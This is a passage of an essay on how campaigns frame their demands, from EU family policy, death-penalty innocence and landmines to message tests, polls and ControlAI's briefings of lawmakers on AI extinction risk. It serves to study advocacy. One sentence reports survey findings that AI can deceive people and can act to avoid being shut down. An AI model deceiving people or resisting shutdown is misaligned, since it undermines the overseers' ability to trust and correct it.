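For her main case, Stratigaki read EU texts from 1974 to 2002 to see what happened to the feminist argument that women could not be equal at work while they did most of the work at home. The EU's first equality programme, in 1982, accepted this argument and called for parents to share responsibilities equally. The second, in 1986, described this sharing as essential to "true equality at work".

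In 1989 a charter of workers' rights spoke of helping men and women to "reconcile" their jobs with their family obligations, rather than to share those obligations. To judge whether a couple shares the work at home, one can ask whether the man does half. But each person reconciles job and family alone, so by the new standard a mother who manages a part-time job and all the housework has succeeded.

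By 1993 the EU was worried about unemployment, and "reconciliation" moved into its employment policy as an argument for flexible working. Officials now promoted part-time work and working from home as ways for women to keep or find jobs. When the Commission drafted employment guidelines in 1997, it left men out of the passage on reconciliation, and national governments put them back in.

Parental leave shows what the movement gained and lost. In 1983 the Commission proposed three months' leave in the name of equal treatment, but governments could not agree on it. A directive passed in 1996 with a different purpose, the reconciliation of work and family life. It kept the three months and did not let one parent transfer leave to the other, but it left pay to national law and considerably improved on existing rights in only three countries. In 2002 governments also set a target of providing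 childcare places by 2010 for 90 per cent of children between three and school age and a third of younger children.

Stratigaki calls this co-optation, and the demand that men do more at home did fade from the texts. But the EU had no authority over family policy, so feminists had to make their case in terms of the labour market from the start. High unemployment would have pushed officials towards flexible work regardless of how the equality programmes were worded. The word "reconciliation" did not always have this effect either. In Sweden, reconciliation policies were aimed largely at men and included a month of leave meant for fathers. An EU text had also used the word in 1974, before "sharing" appeared.

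*Framing the Organisation of Intimacy as a Policy Problem* notes that Stratigaki and another researcher, Duncan, disagree about which shifts in this period were important, and Lewis (2006) describes the interpretation of these policies as contested. Nobody can say whether feminists would have won more by insisting on "sharing", or whether that would have delayed parental leave. The demand eventually returned in a 2019 directive, which gave equal sharing of care as one of its aims and reserved two months of leave for each parent.

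### Innocence and the death penalty

American opponents of the death penalty long argued that the state should not kill, or that the punishment was unconstitutional. In the 1990s lawyers, journalists and students began to prove that some people on death row were innocent. This new argument appealed to the belief, already held by prosecutors and conservative voters, that courts should punish the right person. People could accept it without feeling sympathy for murderers.

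Frank Baumgartner, whose lobbying research found reframing so rare, studied this exception with Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun in a 2008 book. They coded almost 4,000 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2005 and found that innocence and flawed trials dominated the coverage by about 2000. Death sentences fell from more than 300 in 1996 to about 140 in 2005. Using statistical models, they linked the fall to the change in coverage, even after allowing for the number of murders and for public opinion. Most Americans still told pollsters they supported the death penalty.

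The risk was that "don't execute the innocent" would replace "don't execute anyone". In 2005 Mitt Romney, then governor of Massachusetts, took the argument in that direction by proposing a death penalty that would require scientific evidence of guilt. Legislators rejected it. In Illinois, by contrast, the governor halted executions in 2000, after courts had cleared 13 people on death row, one more than the state had executed since the 1970s. A commission recommended dozens of reforms, legislators passed some of them, and the state abolished the death penalty in 2011.

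The new argument worked partly because it was hard to satisfy, since no reform can guarantee that a court will never make a mistake. Abolitionist groups also kept asking for abolition. But other changes contributed too. Murders fell sharply in the 1990s, more states let juries choose life without parole, and defence lawyers improved. Models of newspaper coverage cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the argument.

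### Landmines and the law of war

Diplomats used to treat anti-personnel mines as an arms control question, weighing military usefulness against harm to civilians. In May 1996 this approach produced new restrictions, such as a rule that mines must be detectable, but no ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded in 1992, talked instead about farmers and children who lost their legs years after a war had ended. It wanted governments to give up the weapon completely.

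The political scientist Richard Price showed in 1998 that campaigners had "grafted" the demand for a ban on landmines onto an old rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a buried mine cannot do. They too borrowed official vocabulary, but they took it from the law of war, where a ban made sense. They also addressed the generals' concerns. The Red Cross published a study of past conflicts which found that mines had been of limited military value.

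Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the usual forum, where any state could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty that banned the mines and gave members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields. The campaign got what it had originally asked for, but it had the advantages that the cold war was over, mines were not central to anyone's defence, and the new forum had no veto. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states moved to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

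Campaigners later used the same approach against nuclear weapons. In 2013 and 2014, governments held three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, a subject that the strategists Cohn studied had no words for. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. By using the humanitarian frame, campaigners kept their demand for abolition intact, but they have not yet made a nuclear power disarm.

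### Five checks

Anyone who suspects that a borrowed term has changed a movement's demands can check five things.

1. **Who coined the term?** Its origin gives a clue to what it was meant to do, but only a clue. Officials used "reconciliation" first, and Swedes could still use it to get fathers to take leave.

2. **Who adopted it, and when?** A movement that takes up an official term faces different risks from one whose own term officials have taken over. If the demand shrank before anyone adopted the term, the term did not shrink it.

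3. **What did the movement demand before and after?** The comparison should use bills, petitions and policy papers rather than slogans. The landmine campaign wanted a total ban throughout, while the call for men to do half the care faded from EU texts.

4. **Which duties, budgets or tests changed?** A new term has had a practical effect if somebody must now do something they could previously refuse to do, if money has moved, or if a product or policy has to pass a different test. Parental leave was a real duty, even if a modest one. A programme that only commissions studies is much weaker evidence.

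5. **What else could explain the change?** Elections, recessions and falling crime can all change policy, and a movement that is losing may ask for less whatever words it uses. The most useful comparison is with groups that wanted the same thing and refused the new term. If they also scaled back their demands, the language was probably not the cause.

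## Which descriptions of AI risk move the public?

Advocates can also borrow vocabulary from ordinary people, who tend to talk about AI in terms of job losses, teenagers' use of chatbots or electricity bills. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for doing so. It concludes from a message test that talk of jobs and children is most likely to get Americans to act, and talk of extinction least likely.

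### Jobs and children against extinction

The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In an online survey in October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

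Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk worst or second worst, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about catastrophe, did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method forces people to choose, which is useful because survey respondents tend to rate everything as important. But it only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show how many of them, if any, made people want to write to Congress. No comparison group went without messages, so the scores are not effect sizes in the usual sense. Participants also didn't have to act on the messages they chose. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often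 thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what can be said on a theme. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people picked the theme's messages as best about as often as worst. A better message about extinction might also have scored higher. In the study behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, the most compelling story was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The stories it beat came from news reports.

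Trippenbach and colleagues blame the weakness of extinction messages on people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the messages' lack of connection to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They are campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to do badly, but they were looking for a message that would mobilise people.

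Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join a campaign. In March 2026 the group reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are index points, not percentages of people willing to act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

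Extinction ranked at the bottom in two quite different tests, one in Britain and one in the United States. The results at the top were much less consistent. The environment, which came first in Britain, was not among the six themes in the American test.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in individuals. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group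 read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they thought such harm would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce that drop. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

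This is good evidence that readers who start to worry about extinction don't stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about institutions such as legislatures, which have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

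### Worry, action, policy and votes

Some studies appear to contradict each other because researchers measured different things. A person can worry about AI and support a law to control it, but do nothing about it themselves and vote based on food prices.

**Concern** is the easiest response to measure. Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies of psychology and reasoning, asked people how much 16 AI issues worried them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most. Concern can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. These people had chosen to attend, and their initial median of 50 per cent suggests that they were already unusually worried.

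Ranking AI risks by people's **willingness to act** can give a different order from ranking them by concern. The Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found slightly more concern about AI's effect on relationships (60 per cent) than on jobs (57 per cent). In Social Change Lab's trial, people were much more willing to act on jobs than on relationships.

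People may support specific AI policies without believing in the worst risks. In focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. They supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If this holds more widely, an advocate who wants only those measures does not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

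**Voting priority** is the hardest test of whether a description of AI risk moves the public. People in the five countries Seismic surveyed ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, which fits Leicht's view that voters support AI rules without caring much about them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and tracked signatures on Change.org petitions for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, but the subject had not become strongly polarising. They concluded that politicising it reduces its potential to mobilise people. By contrast, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of more than 2,700 British adults, claims that opinions on AI increasingly shape how people vote, though what people tell pollsters may not match how they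 vote.

The finding that extinction is the weakest theme concerns people's willingness to act, or which messages they say would make them act. It does not show that people reject the risk or would oppose a policy against it.

### "Pause", "slow down", "ban" and "regulate"

Polls on AI policy nearly always find majorities for restraint, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, just after FLI's open letter, 69 per cent of Americans polled by YouGov supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". That summer, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

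These polls had different samples and dates, so the gaps between them may have little to do with the verbs. A January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI is more useful because the same British adults answered both questions. Eighty-seven per cent would back a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, while 60 per cent would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

Even this pair differs in more than one way. The law on proof covers the release of AI systems in general, and the ban covers the development of one kind. Some people may have disliked the word "outlaw", and others may have wanted less done. To isolate the word's effect, a pollster would have to ask random halves of a sample about the same rule, calling it a ban for one half and a regulation for the other.

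A single survey answer can also group together people who disagree. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), 64 per cent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes people who would allow it once that proof exists, so a campaigner for a permanent ban cannot claim all 64 per cent as supporters. The survey also found that just under half of Americans could correctly judge whether AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can take actions to avoid being shut down. People who know little about a subject probably rely more on the wording of the question.

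The word "regulate" can also put some people off. The conservatives in Engagious' focus groups distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that nothing would make China hold back if America did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. For that audience, a treaty may be easier to ask for than a new federal regulator, even though it is the larger demand.

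### The case for starting with everyday harms

Advocates who want to lead with everyday harms argue that people already care about them. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested rival statements on voters and found the highest net agreement with populist ones, such as the claim that AI is helping to install "a rich and powerful elite".

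Trippenbach and colleagues add evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in ChatGPT. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. (They acknowledge that searches are a poor guide to lasting engagement.)

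They hope that policies on one harm will then spill over to others. To prevent chatbots from encouraging suicide, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and it could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Their model is environmental policy, where campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause.

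Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a similar argument from organisers. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, says that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the law. Their evidence that the direct approach isn't working includes a March 2026 march against the AI race in San Francisco, which drew a couple of hundred people at most.

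Groups can campaign together without hiding their different aims. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group marched with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, and each group supplied about half of the roughly 300 protesters. Whether it is honest to recruit people on one issue to advance another is a separate question.

Leicht replies in the same Transformer article that a movement that takes up everybody's concerns will drop the issue of extinction, and that the demands that draw crowds, such as moratoriums on data centres, often make poor policy. Someone who objects to a data centre behind the local school may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere, and parents may be satisfied with age limits. Workers have a reason to oppose superintelligence, because AI that could do every job would be the worst outcome for them. But if a halt to AI development caused a recession,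 people who had joined to protect their jobs might want to end the halt.

Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that nobody should build a popular movement narrowly around AI safety, and they warn that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at parental controls or symbolic bans. California's experience in 2025 gives that warning some support. Its law on companion chatbots, passed after several teenagers' suicides, dealt with self-harm and protecting minors. The duty to publish plans for catastrophic risks came from a separate bill written for that purpose.

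The message tests cannot settle the argument because they did not follow people after the first contact. Engagious found that one script, starting with present harms, could lead both conservatives and liberals to support testing and kill switches. But none of its six measures would stop anyone from building superintelligence. To find out whether people recruited through messages about jobs would support stopping it, researchers would have to recruit others through messages about extinction and present the same demand to both groups months later.

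### After extinction became mainstream news

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Some people thought this was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

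The American message test, Social Change Lab's trial and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments all predate this and the Hugging Face attack, so their rankings may be out of date. That would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, since in 2025 there were few examples of loss of control outside films.

Engagious happened to test the effect of a real example. In July 2026 its script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to fear catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, it replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and no longer thought catastrophe was far-fetched. The story may not account for all of the change, because the firm also revised other parts of the script,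 for instance by admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction. The groups were also small, and there was no control condition. Still, the result suggests that conservatives found an incident more persuasive than a chief executive's warning, and Coxon's and Hubinger's posts were also warnings.

News coverage can also make other themes more prominent. During Social Change Lab's trial, participants wrote more about child safety in the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, peaked. Arguments about extinction could therefore have become much more persuasive since 2025 and still rank below arguments about jobs. A rise in support for regulation after September would not prove that the warnings had caused it either, since Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

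## Do lawmakers turn away when advocates speak of extinction?

Since late 2024, ControlAI's staff have met British lawmakers one at a time, told them that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and asked them to sign a public statement. By July 2026, more than 125 had signed. Many advocates have assumed that politicians would like messages about extinction even less than the public does, and those messages came last in both of the tests that measured what would move the public to act.

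### Forty-five minutes with a stranger

García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes the meetings in detail in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She briefed her first 70 or so lawmakers between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At first she looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and cold emails to everyone else worked better than she had expected.

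She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as drafting a speech. An MP has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, so the office rarely had anyone who could read up on AI. Technology firms often lobbied the lawmakers about AI's benefits. Several lawmakers said it was refreshing to hear about the risks, and they liked being able to ask "silly questions".

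García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and an unknown person from a campaign group will then have to prove it. She starts instead with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of people who signed it. The politician sees the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and wonders why people who build this technology would sign it. She then explains how AI developers train their models and why they don't fully understand the result. If the politician suspects the companies of hype, she points out that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks.

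She avoids terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", and gives politicians lines they can repeat to constituents, such as that AI is "grown, not built". She also quotes Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. So although ControlAI refuses to soften its message, it still borrows the authority of incumbents, more than their vocabulary.

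The objections García Martínez reports are mostly about whether AI is powerful or whether anyone can manage it. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous. Others doubted that a country unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet could control something as powerful as AI. But García Martínez warns that politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that her argument is stupid, so she pays more attention to what they do afterwards, above all whether they sign.

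### What they signed

The pledge is four sentences long. In the first, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then praise specialised AI for science and medicine, and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

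Extinction therefore appears only as something other people have warned about. The lawmaker herself asserts only a danger to security, and the remedy is one the government had already promised. A cautious MP could sign without thinking extinction likely or wanting a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez says that people nevertheless told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

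ControlAI led with extinction in the meetings, but its pledge added the language of security and asked for less than the worldwide ban it wants. The campaign's results are good evidence that British politicians will listen to someone who talks about extinction. They are weaker evidence that politicians will make the same claim themselves or accept the remedy ControlAI wants.

### The numbers

By mid-May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez and her colleagues supported the campaign. The number of supporters passed 100 in December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

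The May figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis that lgonza, a member of the activist network Torchbearer Community, wrote with a co-author. The analysis reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5 per cent among politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings with one such politician each would have produced fewer than 80 signatures, so dozens of people probably signed by email or before their meeting started.

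The rise from a third to about a half may mean that the briefings improved, or that signing felt safer once a hundred colleagues had signed. The two rates may also measure different things. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number of supporters at "more than 125", so either recruitment had slowed or the figure was old.

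### Was the fear groundless?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy of informing every relevant politician and official directly, thinks the campaign has proved that lawmakers will listen to warnings of extinction. Before it started, policy experts told him that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window for politicians, and some advised him to work on current issues instead. After 112 lawmakers had signed, he declared the experts wrong. In his view, persuasion is the easiest step because politicians, like everyone else, want to stay alive. He thinks they lack information, and he blames AI safety organisations for worrying about respectability instead of providing it. He also considers it dishonest for people who work in AI policy and believe in the extinction risk not to make that belief clear.

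Some readers were impressed by his argument, including the director of a French group that does similar work. Others thought he had shown very little. One critic counted 35 MPs among the 112, out of 650 in the Commons, and noted that 33 had recently signed a parliamentary motion, which suggested to the critic that plenty of MPs simply dislike AI. The critic then looked up what five randomly chosen signatories had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. Five people are too few to estimate how many signatories care about losing control of AI, but nobody in the discussion named an MP who treats it as a top priority.

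Alfour pointed to two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords in January 2026. The critic replied that the Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day. Another reader argued that information may be enough to get someone to sign a vague statement, but that lawmakers won't pass a law that costs companies a lot of money unless they accept the whole view of AI behind it. Alfour did not really dispute this. He said he wanted a sequence of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last.

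The conversion rate also leaves out everyone who ignored ControlAI's emails. A politician who agrees to spend 45 minutes with a group of that name is probably more open to its argument than one who doesn't reply, so we can't use the rate to predict what would happen if ControlAI met all 650 MPs.

### Compared with what?

Even a perfect sample would not show whether the extinction message gained or lost ControlAI support, because nobody offered similar lawmakers the same pledge without its first sentence. The message lost support if, for example, 80 per cent would have signed a version that mentioned only security, but gained support if only 30 per cent would have.

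lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others in Britain and conclude that its recruitment was among the fastest. They disclose an obvious conflict of interest. Their network collaborates with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff founded it, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Their closest comparison is Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. ControlAI found 125 in 16 months with roughly three people working on Parliament, and its subject was much less familiar.

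ControlAI compares less well if one counts only MPs. It had about 46 after 16 months, whereas the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, had 87 after a year. The Pledge also had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and a public that already agreed with it. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, which Parliament passed about three and a half years after the campaign began. None of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison measures how well ControlAI recruits but provides little evidence about its choice of words.

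ControlAI's earlier work offers another rough comparison. It ran short campaigns on the 2023 AI summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, and Alfour says the results were unclear until it switched to briefing lawmakers about superintelligence. But it changed its method along with its message, and AI became more capable in the meantime.

A randomised experiment would be better, and a study published in 2023 shows that it is possible. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or neither, and tracked engagement such as clicks on links. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, even though AI is a technical subject. This suggests that García Martínez is right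 to use memorable examples as well as distinguished names. But the emails dealt with ethical and economic questions, not extinction, and clicking on a link commits a politician to even less than a pledge does. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment comparing emails about extinction with emails about security.

### From a pledge to a ban

ControlAI has since asked lawmakers for more than signatures, which partly answers the complaint that signing commits them to little. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the UK. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a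 superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

These people publicly backed the remedy that ControlAI actually wants, though they too described superintelligence as a "national and international security threat". It is hard to say how much the briefings contributed, because the letter came after the Hugging Face attack and a summer of similar disclosures. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* credits those events with catching lawmakers' attention. Sobel's bill, moreover, is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law and often serves to publicise an issue.

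A few supporters have done more than sign. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued for a prohibition in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. Browne (2026) writes that superintelligence would strip all states of their sovereignty and "could extinguish humanity". He seems to see no need to choose between the two framings. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, another peer, wants Britain to lead the way to an international pause.

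Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but also that Britain was being left behind and depended entirely on American and Chinese models. For her, success would mean "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" as well as official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. The pledge allows for this, since it praises specialised AI. But a government could easily deliver the investment and stop there, so even a lawmaker who accepts the extinction argument may end up promoting a remedy that serves her other priorities.

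### Canada and the United States

The Canadian pledge is a tougher test of the wording. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the signatories state that superintelligence poses an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war, call protection from it a national security priority, and want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it. MPs and senators from several parties have signed. One ControlAI staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and the work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the witnesses included himself, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. Canadian politicians therefore heard the case from several people who put it bluntly.

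In the United States, the published figures mostly measure activity. By May 2026, ControlAI had used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to brief 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. ControlAI says it has also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages asking for a ban. These figures show that congressional offices will meet with advocates, but not how many members agreed with what they heard.

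Some American politicians now use the same language in public. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define to include AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Their bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that in November Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, urged Democrats to put it at the top of their agenda "on day 1".

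ControlAI should not be credited with this bill. The group had been showing its own draft to offices in both parties, and Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the draft would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar want to restrict much more. Their bill shows that talk of extinction does not frighten off progressive Democrats, but it could also strengthen the Republican suspicion, which Leicht describes, that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

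### Who gets to see ministers

Most of the people ControlAI briefs in Britain are backbenchers and peers, who can embarrass a government but don't decide its policy. lgonza and a co-author searched official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 for meetings between ministers and outside groups about AI. They found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry.

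ControlAI's few meetings with ministers may have causes other than its talk of extinction. The figures don't include how often it asked for a meeting, and its strategy concentrated on Parliament. Other groups outside industry also got few meetings, and presumably not all of them talked about extinction. Companies can offer ministers investment, jobs and technical information, which the exchange theory of lobbying would predict they want. Softer wording would not give a campaign group any of those things. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office and presented a draft bill there.

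The government has said it does not support Sobel's bill, but on 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he was relying on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July. He had plenty of reasons to think so, including an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack a week earlier that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

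Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The lawmakers' letter had asked him to use the chair to seek a ban. He instead proposed an agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He added that he did not want to be alarmist. The letter may have encouraged him, but the cyberattacks and his own officials' advice would probably have been enough without it.

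### The case for saying it plainly

Alfour's argument rests largely on one campaign. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI makes a more general case for candour, based on his dealings with officials in Washington. He describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could begin within three years.

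Soares thinks advocates who fear extinction hurt their case when they talk about terrorists making bioweapons instead. They spend the meeting on something else and teach officials that the problem is smaller than the advocates believe it is. They may also sound evasive because their modest proposals don't match their fear, a mismatch he sees in California's bill SB 1047. He adds that many people who think they have tested the extinction message raised it with visible embarrassment, which their listeners picked up on. He isn't asking anyone to be rude or to feign certainty. An advocate can tell a senator that they don't have to agree about extinction to work together on other things.

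Soares's main evidence is how people received *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also acknowledges that few celebrities answered his emails, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but at that point none would do so in public.

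Those members didn't turn away from talk of extinction, at least in private, but they were afraid of what other people would think if they agreed openly. ControlAI's method deals with this fear better than a book endorsement can, because it shows each politician a list of colleagues who have already signed.

One of Soares's critics agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but disagreed that they should always describe the issue as they see it, whatever the audience. This critic thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that part of the later change came from people who had spent years explaining the danger to members of Congress. Both could be right, and these anecdotes aren't enough to separate the two effects. Another commenter, who put the risk closer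 to 25 per cent, saw a drawback in simply telling officials that the AI race must stop. This commenter thought some ways of stopping it could make things worse, so being honest meant saying which one he or she had in mind.

### Have they heard it at all?

Many officials have apparently never heard any version of the case, though those arguing over candour assume they have. An advocate who briefs ministers' advisers and senior civil servants in Europe estimated that about 88 per cent had never had the conversation, and that another 10 per cent or so had heard a little, mostly from sceptics. These are one person's guesses about the people he or she happens to meet, but they are in line with García Martínez's experience. Miotti likewise told The Epoch Times in December 2025, in an article that California Insider carried, that most lawmakers still had not heard of superintelligence.

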